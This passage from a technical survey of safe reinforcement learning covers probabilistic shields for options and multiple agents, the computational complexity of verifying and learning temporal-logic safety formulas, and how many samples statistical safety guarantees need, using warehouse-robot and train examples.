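*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to longer behaviours, such as "drive to the next crossing", which are called options in reinforcement learning. Once the agent has chosen an option, it follows the option's own rule until the option ends.

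An option is safe if every step of it is safe. The probability that option o is safe from state s obeys the recursion

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here a is the option's next action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. E is the average over the possible actions and next states. For a drive of three steps with safeties of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, the calculation works backwards. The last step has a safety of 0.9, the last two together have 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the whole drive has 0.99 × 0.855 ≈ 0.85.

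The agent would need to know the probability of each next state to compute the average exactly. Instead, a component called a safety critic learns an estimate from experience. After every step, it moves its estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the value on the right-hand side of the recursion. Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the action has a safety of 0.95, and the estimate for the next state is 0.9. If the option continues, the target is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to about 0.54.

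Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if the number of steps an option can take has a maximum. Applying the exact recursion that many times is enough to find the solution. The proof doesn't show that a neural network will learn the right values from a limited number of steps.

One test of the method used LogiCity, a simulated city. On the larger map, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. Its four options were to drive to the next crossing in each direction. When the critic learned during training, the agent had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options and no shield, and 83% fewer than one that received an adjustable penalty for violations. Those two agents were the only baselines that reliably reached the goal.

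In tuning runs, the agent with the adjustable penalty had about 770 violations, so an 83% cut would leave roughly 130. A critic trained in advance reduced violations almost to zero, although this figure appears to exclude any violations during the critic's training.

On a smaller map, the car sometimes repeated its previous action by accident. The one-step shield also learned to reach the goal there, so the two shields can be compared directly. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained in advance.

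Ascari and colleagues obtained these results under favourable assumptions. They took the safety rules to be correct and the sensors to be free of noise, and they supplied the options themselves. The method checks safety only up to the end of an option, so it can approve a drive that ends safely at the entrance to a dead end. The shield also acts only when the agent chooses an option, so something else has to stop the car if a pedestrian steps onto the road halfway to the next crossing.

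### Several agents, each with a shield

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) gives each agent its own ProbLog shield and extends the safety loss to Q-learning, a training method that estimates the long-term reward of each action.

They prove that the agents' joint policy is at least as safe with shields as without, in the sense that each agent is at least as safe according to its own program. Accidents can still become more likely overall. Suppose two robots approach a one-lane aisle from opposite ends, and each robot's program gives the aisle a safety of 1 and a detour a safety of 0.5. If each robot chooses the aisle half the time without a shield, it chooses the aisle two thirds of the time with one. The probability that they meet in the aisle rises from 25% to 44%, and the probability that neither has an accident falls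 from 31% to 25%. To prevent this, each program needs a rule about what the other robot may do.

In their experiments, Chatterji and Acar used "safe" to mean any desired behaviour, including cooperation. One of their games was the stag hunt, in which two players earn the most if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone is penalised. Across several games, shielded agents broke fewer rules and cooperated more. Shielding only some of the agents sometimes improved the behaviour of the others as well.

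### Blocking or reweighting?

Blocking is better than reweighting when a single accident would be unacceptable and engineers have a reliable model. For example, a warehouse robot should never bring water and rubidium together, so a shield that only makes this less likely isn't enough. If the model is correct and a safe action always exists, a strict blocking shield prevents every violation, including during training. A reweighting shield doesn't guarantee this unless its safety information is perfect.

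Shielding requires a model, which takes work to build. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article, describes shielding as a way to ensure provable safety, but the proof applies only to the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields that adapt by learning the model.

Reweighting needs only sensor probabilities and rules about immediate danger. It also uses weak evidence that a shield with rounded readings would ignore. If the camera reports an obstacle with probability 0.4, rounding turns this into "no obstacle", and the blocking shield lets the car accelerate. But the risk of a crash is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so reweighting makes the car less likely to accelerate.

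Blocking doesn't require rounding, though. An engineer could use the same ProbLog program and block every action with a safety below 0.99. In the original car example, this would remove accelerating and leave the other four actions. Yang and colleagues did not test a shield of this kind, so their experiments don't show that reweighting is better than every form of blocking.

As a middle way, the shield can multiply each action's probability by its safety five times instead of once. The car then accelerates only 0.2% of the time and, by the program's estimate, has about a 98% chance of getting through 20 steps safely, compared with 3%. But a false alarm from the camera also stops the car almost completely. For most robots, it would make sense to block actions whose estimated risk is above a fixed limit and reweight the rest.

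## When can a learned safety notion be verified by computer?

An engineer may want a computer to answer four different questions about a safety formula:

- Does this robot's policy satisfy it?
- Can any policy satisfy it?
- Is it consistent, meaning that at least one Markov chain could satisfy it?
- Which formula fits the data in the first place?

Checking a given policy usually takes little computation. Searching for a policy and testing for consistency are both undecidable for PCTL as a whole, so no program can solve either problem correctly for every input. A program may still succeed on many inputs, and for some simpler languages it can solve every case.

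### Checking a given policy

To check a step-bounded PCTL formula on a Markov chain, the program goes through every transition once per step of the horizon, for each P operator. With a million transitions, a horizon of 20 steps and two P operators, this takes about 40 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. Without a horizon, the program solves a system of equations with one unknown per state. Either way, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. This is also true for an MDP, where the program takes a maximum or minimum over the actions.

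LTL formulas can cost far more, because the program first turns the formula into an automaton that remembers everything about the past that may still matter. Suppose a warehouse has n yes/no sensors, b₁ to bₙ, and an alarm that sounds at most once. The following formula means that the alarm sounds and that the sensor readings at that moment had already occurred together at some earlier step:

F(¬alarm ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ), where Cᵢ = (bᵢ ∧ F(alarm ∧ bᵢ)) ∨ (¬bᵢ ∧ F(alarm ∧ ¬bᵢ))

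Each extra sensor adds only one more C to the formula. But the alarm could come at any time, so the automaton has to remember which of the 2ⁿ combinations of readings have occurred so far. There are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of combinations, which is 256 for three sensors and over four billion for five. No method for checking LTL on an MDP avoids this doubly exponential growth in the worst case. On a Markov chain, where there are no actions to choose, other methods reduce the growth to a single exponential.

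Learned formulas are usually too short for this to matter. PriTL also has to compare candidate formulas to avoid checking the same requirement twice. The comparison can take doubly exponential time in theory, but Roy and colleagues report that modern solvers do it efficiently.

### Counting possible worlds

For a ProbLog program, checking means computing the probability of "safe" or "danger". Suppose the program has n independent facts, each with probability 1/2. Every possible world then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so

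P(danger) × 2ⁿ = the number of worlds in which "danger" is true.

Any method that computes this probability exactly can therefore count the solutions of a logical formula. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

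The difficulty comes from facts that influence the result in several ways. If each fact affects "danger" through only one rule, the program can compute the result from the facts in a single pass. If fog can blind two sensors together, the program has to calculate once with fog and once without. Ten such shared causes may require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations. Leaving them out makes the program faster but causes it to underestimate the danger.

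### Searching for a policy

For a formula with a single P, taking the maximum over the actions shows whether any policy can satisfy it. With several P operators, this method may use a different policy for each. Suppose two stacks each need a separator, and the robot has time for one move, which succeeds with probability 0.9. One policy makes the left stack safe with probability 0.9, and another does the same for the right stack. A model checker that takes a separate maximum for each P will accept

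P≥0.8[F≤1 left_safe] ∧ P≥0.8[F≤1 right_safe]

although no single policy satisfies both parts. pCTL-REBEL also defines P by a maximum, so its positive answers to such formulas need a second look.

Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, study the harder problem of finding one policy for the whole formula. Their logic is PCTL with an addition, the ability to compare the probabilities of different events. The cost depends on the formula and on what the policy may do:

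| Type of formula | No memory, no random choices | Memory, no random choices | Memory and random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| every temporal operator has a horizon | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | at most exponential memory |
| a formula of that type must hold in every state the robot ever reaches | NP-complete | at most doubly exponential time | undecidable |
| the whole logic | NP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

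PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of computer memory, but they are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

An example for the middle row is the requirement that, from every state it reaches, the robot has at least a 0.95 probability of getting to a good state within five steps. A policy without random choices can behave in only finitely many ways over the next five steps, so a program can list these short plans and repeatedly delete those that cannot continue without violating the requirement. Random choices allow infinitely many plans, and their probabilities can encode the counters of a simple computer. A general method for finding policies with random choices that meet the requirement would therefore also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which is undecidable.

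These results matter less to an engineer who already has a policy, because she can train a robot by any method and then check the resulting Markov chain. But if the policy fails the check, she may have no way to find out whether a better one exists.

### When the robot cannot see everything

If the robot's camera cannot tell water containers from rubidium containers, the model is a partially observable MDP, in which a policy can use only the observations and not the true state. When there is no horizon, it is undecidable whether any policy meets a threshold such as 0.9, even if the policy may have only finite memory (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*).

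Approximate answers can't always be computed either. Suppose we know that either some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every policy succeeds with probability at most 0.01. No program can always determine which is true. The robot has to act on its belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs.

Whether a policy can satisfy a requirement with probability 1 is easier to decide than whether it can meet a lower threshold, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for every requirement LTL can express, a program can decide in exponential time whether some finite-memory policy satisfies it with probability 1. The upper bound on the memory such a policy needs is 2^(3d|S|) memory states, where |S| is the number of states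 in the model and d measures the complexity of the requirement. For ten states and d = 2, the bound is 2⁶⁰, or more than 10¹⁸. If the requirement is only to avoid certain states forever, exponential time is enough even when the policy's memory is unlimited, according to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009). But if every action carries some risk, no policy can meet the requirement with probability 1.

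Threshold questions become decidable again when the horizon is fixed, because random choices cannot raise the best probability and there are only finitely many policies without them. But the number of these policies grows fast. With two actions and two possible observations after each, there are 128 for three steps and over two billion for five. Checking a given finite-memory policy is still easy, because pairing its memory with the states of the warehouse gives an ordinary Markov chain.

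### Testing whether a formula is consistent

Suppose one learned rule is P≥0.9[F≤3 apart] and another is P≥0.2[G≤3 ¬apart]. The two events exclude each other, but the rules require their probabilities to add up to at least 1.1, so no Markov chain satisfies both. This contradiction is easy to spot, but no program can find every contradiction in PCTL.

In LTL and CTL, every consistent formula has a model below a certain size, so a program can in principle try all the small ones. PCTL has no such limit, and some consistent PCTL formulas have only infinite models. An example is

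P>0[G(¬crash ∧ P>0[F crash])]

which requires a positive probability that the robot never crashes although a crash always remains possible. In a finite chain, the probability of an eventual crash cannot fall below some fixed minimum while a crash remains possible, so a robot that stays in such states forever crashes with probability 1. In an infinite chain, the risk per step could be 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, and the robot would avoid a crash forever with probability 0.58.

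Considering only finite chains doesn't solve the problem. A program can decide whether a formula has a model with exactly five states, or six, but it cannot work out when to stop trying larger numbers. Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, prove this by storing whole numbers in pairs of probabilities. With suitable constants, the first probability in the pair is 0.5 for the number 0, and the rule

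x → 0.1875/(1 − x)

adds one. The number 1 is then 0.375, 2 is 0.3 and 3 is about 0.268. A formula can force the states of a chain to follow this rule and its reverse, so it can describe the run of a simple computer with two counters. The formula has a finite model only if the counters stay within some limit, and no program can always predict whether they will.

In *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, Chodil and Kučera (2025) showed that the general case, which allows infinite chains, is also undecidable, even if F and G are the only temporal operators. The question had been open for 30 years. Their result implies that no set of sound proof rules can derive every PCTL formula that is always true. They also list the cases that remain decidable. If the only thresholds are 0 and 1, the problem can be decided in exponential time. If every operator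 has a horizon, each consistent formula has a tree-shaped model of limited size. Learn-pCTL produces only formulas with a horizon, so an engineer could always test them for consistency.

She will rarely need to, because the examples used to learn a formula usually prove it consistent. If PriTL returns a formula that is true of every good Markov chain in the sample, any one of those chains is a model of it. Contradictions are more likely when she joins rules from different experts or data sets with "and". She can then check the combined formula on the good examples, and if any of them satisfies it, the formula is consistent.

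### Finding a formula that fits

Suppose three shifts ended in accidents. The first log records a leak and a jolt, the second a jolt and a spill, and the third a spill and a leak. The log of a safe shift contains none of these events. No single event occurs in all three accident logs, but F(leak ∨ jolt) is true of all three and false of the safe log. Finding the shortest formula of this kind requires finding the smallest set of events that includes at least one from every accident log. With 40 kinds of event, there are almost 850 million possible sets of ten.

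This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) use it to show that finding the shortest formula is NP-complete for languages with F and "or" when the number of event types is unlimited. They also classify all 32 languages that use some of F, G, X, "and" and "or", without "not" or "until". For a fixed set of event types, learning takes polynomial time unless the language combines X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", or G with "or". With any of these pairs, learning is NP-complete even with two or three event types.

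The simplest method tries every formula in order of size. Its running time is proportional to the number of logs and their length, but the size of the formula matters much more. With three event types, there are at most 32ᵏ formulas of size up to k, or about 34 million for k = 5 and 10¹⁵ for k = 10. Adding one more operator to the language raises this limit to 36ᵏ, which is more than three times as high for k = 10.

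A learner could accept a formula that is not the shortest. For a language with only X and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds a formula at most three times as long as the shortest one. Such approximation is harder in other languages.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, extend the analysis to "until" and to CTL. Learning is NP-complete for both LTL and CTL if formulas may contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and", "or" and "until". If the user fixes the number of these operators in advance, learning LTL becomes easy because the remaining operators combine in few distinct ways. For example, FGF a means the same as GF a. In CTL, however, each X can refer to some next state or to all next states, so ten of them in a row give 1,024 different formulas. Learning CTL therefore stays NP-complete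 if the language includes X, but takes polynomial time if it doesn't.

Learning PCTL or PLTL has an additional cost, because testing a candidate means running a model checker instead of reading through a log.

### From a few features to a trillion states

Verification can be too slow even when its running time is polynomial in the number of states. If n yes/no features describe the warehouse, there can be 2ⁿ states, so each additional sensor can double the size of the model. With 20 features there can be about a million states, with 30 a billion and with 40 a trillion.

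Relational abstraction reduces the number of cases by treating similar objects alike. For example, ten containers that may each leak or not have 1,024 combinations, but if only the number of leaking containers matters, 11 cases are enough. pCTL-REBEL relies on this kind of symmetry.

A safety-only model instead leaves out features that are irrelevant to the formula. If 15 of the 40 features are relevant, at most 32,768 states remain. Pranger and Könighofer note that building such a model can take considerable effort and expertise. This is partly because a feature can matter without appearing in the formula. The formula may mention only water and rubidium, but a low battery could make the gripper drop one onto the other. If the probabilities in the model are doubtful, the engineer can replace them with the choices of an imaginary opponent, which gives a guarantee for the worst case.

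A learning program benefits less from safety-only models because nobody knows in advance which features the final formula will contain, so the model must include every feature that any candidate formula might use.

### Neural networks and continuous states

Verification changes little when the policy is a neural network, provided the model has a manageable number of states. The checking program runs the network once for each state the robot can reach, records the probability of each action, and uses these probabilities to build an ordinary Markov chain. Tools for this already exist, and Pranger and Könighofer mention work that uses the model checker STORM to verify trained policies against PCTL formulas.

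If the network receives camera images or exact positions, the program cannot check the inputs one by one, so it has to prove properties of whole regions of inputs, for example that the car brakes everywhere within two metres of a wall. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and the network computes a linear function as long as the same units stay on. But 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁵. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain all the outputs for a region. This range can be so wide that the proof fails even though the policy is safe, and the program then has to split the region and try again.

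Continuous states also make the model itself infinite, so engineers usually divide it into cells. A floor of 10 by 10 metres divided into 10-centimetre squares has 10,000 cells. Adding 20 speeds and 20 directions gives four million states, and halving the width of the cells in all four dimensions multiplies this by 16. For a reliable guarantee, the program must assume the worst position within each cell, so coarse cells make a robot look more dangerous than it is.

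Simulation avoids these problems if the formula has a time horizon and contains only one P operator. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states or the complexity of the network. The result is a statistical estimate for one policy and does not prove that the policy satisfies the formula.

### Choosing a language

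A richer language can express more safety notions, but it gives the learner more candidates and can make each one harder to check. Several restrictions make the computations easier:

| Restriction | What it makes possible | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| a horizon on every operator | deciding consistency and finding a policy | requirements about "ever" |
| a single P | finding a policy by taking one maximum | limits on entering precarious states, and separate risk limits for separate hazards |
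| only 0 and 1 as thresholds | deciding consistency, and finding a finite-memory policy under partial observation | any tolerance for small risks |
| policies without memory or random choices | finding a policy in at most exponential time | tasks in which the right action depends on the past |
| at most b objects in each state | checking with an unlimited supply of objects | larger collections of objects |
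| a fixed number of "and", "or" and "until" | learning LTL in polynomial time | rules with many conditions or exceptions |

GR(1), a form of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from the system's guarantees, is another useful compromise. For general LTL, constructing a controller that works in any environment takes doubly exponential time. Kouteili and colleagues cite a method for GR(1) whose running time is proportional to n³mk, for n states, m assumptions and k guarantees. Adding one yes/no variable can double n, which makes the calculation eight times as long.

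A smaller language helps only if the learning program takes advantage of it, as the GR(1) learner of Kouteili and colleagues does. When they restricted ATLAS, the general LTL learner, to a simple GR(1) pattern, it solved 22 of the 60 hardware problems, compared with 33 without the restriction. One reason may be that the pattern was too narrow, since it left out the part of GR(1) for conditions that must always hold.

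The languages used for learning and checking can differ. An engineer can learn a short formula with one P operator and a horizon, then write a stricter one by hand, with nested P operators and no horizon. Checking a finished policy against the stricter formula takes only polynomial time in the size of the model.

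## What does a guarantee based on a learned safety notion cover?

Suppose a manager labels some warehouse states, a program learns a formula from them, and a model checker reports that the robot's policy satisfies the formula. It is tempting to call the robot "verified safe", but that conclusion depends on five separate claims:

| Claim | How to establish it | How it could fail in the warehouse |
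|---|---|---|
| The policy satisfies the formula in the model. | proof | An engineer retrains the policy after the check. |
| The model matches the world. | statistical estimate | The gripper drops containers more often than the model predicts. |
| The symbols match what they stand for. | statistical estimate | The camera takes a water container for a separator. |
| The formula agrees with the examples. | proof | The learning program overlooks a conflict with a dangerous example. |
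| The formula agrees with what people mean by safe in new cases. | statistical estimate at best | A container leaks sideways, which no example showed. |

A computer can prove the claims about the policy and the examples because everything those claims refer to is stored in it. The other three claims are about the world or people, so supporting them requires data.

Even the provable claims have limits. For instance, Learn-pCTL's consistency test can accept a formula that is true in a state the expert labelled dangerous. Checking a policy by simulation gives only an estimate.

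### How many examples does a formula need?

Suppose a learning program chooses among H formulas and returns one that fits all n examples. A formula that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most H such formulas, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most H · e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the program needs

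n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

PriTL's longest search on the frozen lake covered 7,314 formulas. If their thresholds were fixed in advance, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence would require (8.90 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,190 examples. PriTL had 20, and with that many the same calculation guarantees only an error below about 59%. The learned formula's actual error may be much lower, but this calculation can't establish that from 20 examples.

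Doubling the number of formulas adds only about 70 required examples, whereas halving the permitted error doubles the number required. PriTL also sets its thresholds from the data, which gives it more formulas to choose from. With 100 possible thresholds for each formula, it needs about 1,650 examples.

The calculation assumes that some formula fits every example. Rens and colleagues similarly assume that an unknown target formula in their language separates safe states from unsafe ones. If labels may be wrong, or the language may be too weak, the program has to estimate each formula's error rate instead. Estimating all 7,314 rates to within one percentage point takes up to about 63,000 examples.

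The examples also have to be independent and come from the same source as the new cases. A manager who labels 1,190 frames from one video has probably labelled the same few arrangements many times.

Testing a finished formula on fresh cases takes fewer examples than bounding its error from the examples it was learned from, because only one formula is under test and the ln H term drops out. If the formula agrees with the expert on 300 fresh, randomly chosen cases, its error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

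### What a clean record shows

The same calculation applies to accidents. If a policy violates a formula in a fraction p of its runs, it completes n independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs give a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate.

An engineer can also allow a few violations in a test. To show that the violation rate is at most 1%, she needs 299 runs if she allows none, 473 if she allows one and 628 if she allows two. She has to choose the number of runs before she starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if she keeps going until the record looks good enough.

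### Small errors in the model add up

If the model assigns at most 0.005 of the probability to the wrong next states for every state and action, a probability calculated over 20 steps can be wrong by up to 20 × 0.005 = 0.10.

For example, in the model, the careful warehouse policy keeps water and rubidium apart with probability 0.99 per step, or 0.82 over 20 steps, so it satisfies P≥0.8[G≤20 apart]. If the real gripper's figure is 0.985 per step, the probability over 20 steps is only 0.74, and the formula is false for the real system even though the proof is correct for the model.

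Measuring a risk of about 0.01 to within 0.005 takes roughly 1,500 attempts at the action. This accuracy isn't enough for an eight-hour shift of 480 steps, because the limit on the total error is 480 × 0.005 = 2.4, and an error in a probability can never exceed 1.

The errors from the different claims also add up. Suppose a proof limits the risk over 20 steps to 0.05 in the model, and model errors can add 0.10. If the camera misreads an important symbol with probability at most 0.001 per step, this adds at most 0.02 over the 20 steps. If at most 1% of the robot's runs satisfy the formula even though people would call them dangerous, this adds at most 0.01. The total is 0.18, so a policy "verified 95% safe" may be only 82% safe. If each of the three estimates holds with 95% confidence, all three hold with at least 85% confidence.

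### Calling danger safe is the worse mistake

A limit on the overall error treats labeling a safe state dangerous the same as labeling a dangerous state safe. In a warehouse, the first mistake makes the robot take a detour, but the second may cause an explosion. If one warehouse state in a hundred is dangerous, a formula that labels every state safe is wrong only 1% of the time, so it satisfies a 1% limit.

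The manager should therefore set a separate limit for dangerous states. To show that a formula misses at most 1% of them, she can test it on 300 randomly chosen dangerous states. If one state in a hundred is dangerous, she may have to look through 30,000 states to find 300.

If the learned notion produces a probability of danger p instead of a yes or no, she can also include the costs. Suppose missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating a state as dangerous is then better whenever

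1,000 · p > 1 · (1 − p)

which means p > 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand of the states given a 0.1% risk is dangerous. If 40 out of 10,000 such states were dangerous, rather than the expected ten or so, the estimate would be far too low.

Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. If one state in a hundred is dangerous, an estimate of 1% for every state is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use it to identify which states to avoid.

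### What changes when the agent optimises

An agent that tries to maximize its reward under a learned safety formula searches the plans the formula accepts, including any it accepts by mistake. Suppose the manager's examples all show stacked containers, and the learned formula forbids putting water on rubidium. A robot rewarded for saving floor space may place leaking water containers beside the rubidium. The formula was right about the states in the manager's examples, but the robot's plan leads to a state that wasn't among them.

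Suppose the formula is right about 990 of 1,000 possible plans and wrongly accepts the other ten, which are dangerous shortcuts. An agent that picks one of the 1,000 plans at random picks a shortcut 1% of the time. But if the shortcuts are the fastest plans, an agent that picks the fastest accepted plan always takes one, even though the formula is wrong about only 1% of plans.

The same thing happens with estimated risks. Suppose each of ten actions has a true failure risk of 5%, and an engineer has tried each one 20 times. The probability that at least one action had no failures in its trials is about 99%. An agent that chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk will almost always choose one with an estimate of zero, although its true risk is 5%. Each estimate was unbiased, but picking the lowest one favours estimates that happen to be too low.

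Training runs also violate the independence assumption, because they come from a series of policies, each dependent on how the previous ones performed. The formula also affects what data the agent can collect. An agent that never enters forbidden states gathers no evidence that some of them are harmless, and it may discover a missing prohibition only through an accident.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. A policy with a violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If an engineer retrains and retests until a policy passes, and 20 successive policies all have this violation rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5%, she can plan for 20 tests and require about 600 clean runs in each. Each test needs new runs and a policy that stays fixed throughout.

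### A risk budget for the whole run

Researchers have developed several ways to strengthen a guarantee, and each secures different claims. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall strengthen the proof that the policy satisfies the formula in the model. Their shield gives the agent a risk budget q, the highest probability of an accident it may still incur. When the agent chooses an action a, it also chooses a budget α(s′) for each possible next state s′. For a single action, these budgets have to meet two conditions:

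Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all next states

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for each next state

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from s′. It is 1 for a state in which the accident has already happened.

Each step of the earlier shortcut carries a 5% risk of a crash. With a budget of 0.05 for the whole run, the first step uses 0.05 × 1, leaving nothing, so the robot has to stop. With a budget of 0.10, it has (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ 0.053 left after the first step, which is enough for a second step but leaves less than 0.003 after that.

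The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also describes a simpler scheme that fixes a shrinking allowance for each step in advance, so that the allowances add up to no more than the overall limit. If the limit is 0.05 and the allowances are 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, the robot can't take even one step of the shortcut. Letting the agent allocate its own budget avoids this waste.

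The proof also depends on how the program calculates β. The usual recursion approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall use methods that also give an upper bound.

Every memoryless policy in the shielded model provably stays within the budget, provided the state includes the remaining budget. Optimising for reward therefore can't break this part of the guarantee. The method also works for a learned LTL formula if the formula is a safety property, because the program can combine the formula's automaton with the model and treat every violation as a state to avoid.

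The method secures only the claim about the policy. It takes the safety-relevant probabilities as known and the labels "safe" and "unsafe" as correct.

### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address the possible mismatch between the model and the world. They replace each exact probability in the model with a set of possible values and build the shield to account for all of them. They prove that the shield permits all policies that are safe across these values, and no others.

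Suppose the robot crashed in 50 of 1,000 attempts at one step of the shortcut. The 95% range for the risk is about 3.7% to 6.5%. If the shield uses the upper figure, a budget of 0.10 leaves (0.10 − 0.065)/0.935 ≈ 0.037 after the first step, which isn't enough for a second step. More attempts would narrow the range and might allow the second step.

The sets come from existing sampling methods, which provide a chosen level of confidence. This confidence has to apply to all the sets together. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and the set for each pair is 95% reliable, about 50 sets will probably miss the true value. Raising the reliability of each set to 99.995% keeps the chance of any miss to at most 5%.

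Robust shielding therefore proves the claim about the policy and supports the claim about the model statistically. That statistical support assumes that the model contains the right states. If the risk depends on whether the floor is wet and the model has no symbol for a wet floor, data from dry days will give a narrow range around a value that is wrong for wet days.

Other shields use a learned model without guaranteed bounds on its errors. They simulate many futures in the model and block an action if too many of those futures are unsafe. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) derives probabilistic guarantees for such a method but acknowledges that they are weaker than those of classical shields. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of how likely an unsafe future is under the learned model, but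 it doesn't correct errors in the model.

### Measuring the world while the agent acts

A train would run too slowly if an engineer who didn't know exactly how well it brakes assumed the worst. Feng, Zhu and colleagues developed a language for shields that allow more actions as the agent learns about its surroundings (*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, 2025).

In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a point e. When the driver or control program requests an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is

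θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown numbers. The shield uses a lower bound on θ, written θ_low, and an upper bound on φ, written φ_up. If B is the strongest braking the controller can request, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least θ_low · B − φ_up. At speed v it can therefore stop within

v² / (2(θ_low · B − φ_up))

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With θ_low = 0.8 and φ_up = 0.1, the shield has to allow 286 metres for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, it has to allow only 222 metres.

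An expert proves in advance that the shield is safe for all permitted values of the bounds, so the train doesn't need a new proof after each measurement. The method also requires that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

The bounds come from noisy measurements of the acceleration. When the train coasts, u is zero, so each measurement is φ plus noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.01. Adding 0.048 to that average gives an upper bound on φ that is too low only about once in a million. The agent can also learn how to use its total allowance for wrong bounds, for example by saving some for a moment when a better bound would be especially useful.

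In another version, the slope of the track varies, so old measurements can become less reliable as the train moves. A known constant k limits how quickly the slope's effect changes with distance. A bound measured at position x_i therefore applies at position x after adding k|x − x_i|.

Feng and colleagues demonstrate the framework in four case studies. The framework proves the claim about the policy for every model in a family. It also establishes the part of the claim about the model that concerns the values of the unknown quantities. The true behaviour must still belong to the family, and the noise must match the engineer's description. If wet leaves suddenly halve the braking force, measurements from a dry track no longer give a valid bound on θ. People supply the symbols and the requirement to stop before e.

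### Repairing a specification when an assumption fails

An unexpected event may also violate the logical assumptions behind a formula. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump has to run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original GR(1) specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other.

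Their system, RepairRL, watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it repairs the specification in stages:

- An inductive logic programming tool weakens the assumptions so that they permit what has just happened.
- Another program checks whether some controller can still satisfy all the rules.
- If not, the program produces an example of how the surroundings could force a violation, and the learning tool weakens the rules until a controller can satisfy them.
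- The system builds a new shield from the result.

In the mine, the first rule becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump must run next". Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested it in one where it could fail. They repeated the training ten times. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Agent | Runs that satisfied the repaired rules | Average reward |
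|---|---|---|
| fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| learning agent, fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| learning agent, RepairRL | 100% | −765 |

RepairRL followed the repaired rules and still earned almost as much as the agent with the fixed shield. Agents trained with two other methods, which penalise violations, obeyed the rules in the original mine but succeeded in only about 1% of runs in the new one.

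However, Georgescu and colleagues measured success by the repaired rules, so a run can count as a success even if methane persists and the water stays high for a long time. They put the methane rule first because they assume that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. This priority is probably right, but the program didn't derive it from the broken assumption. The repair could equally have kept the rule about water and allowed the pump to run in methane.

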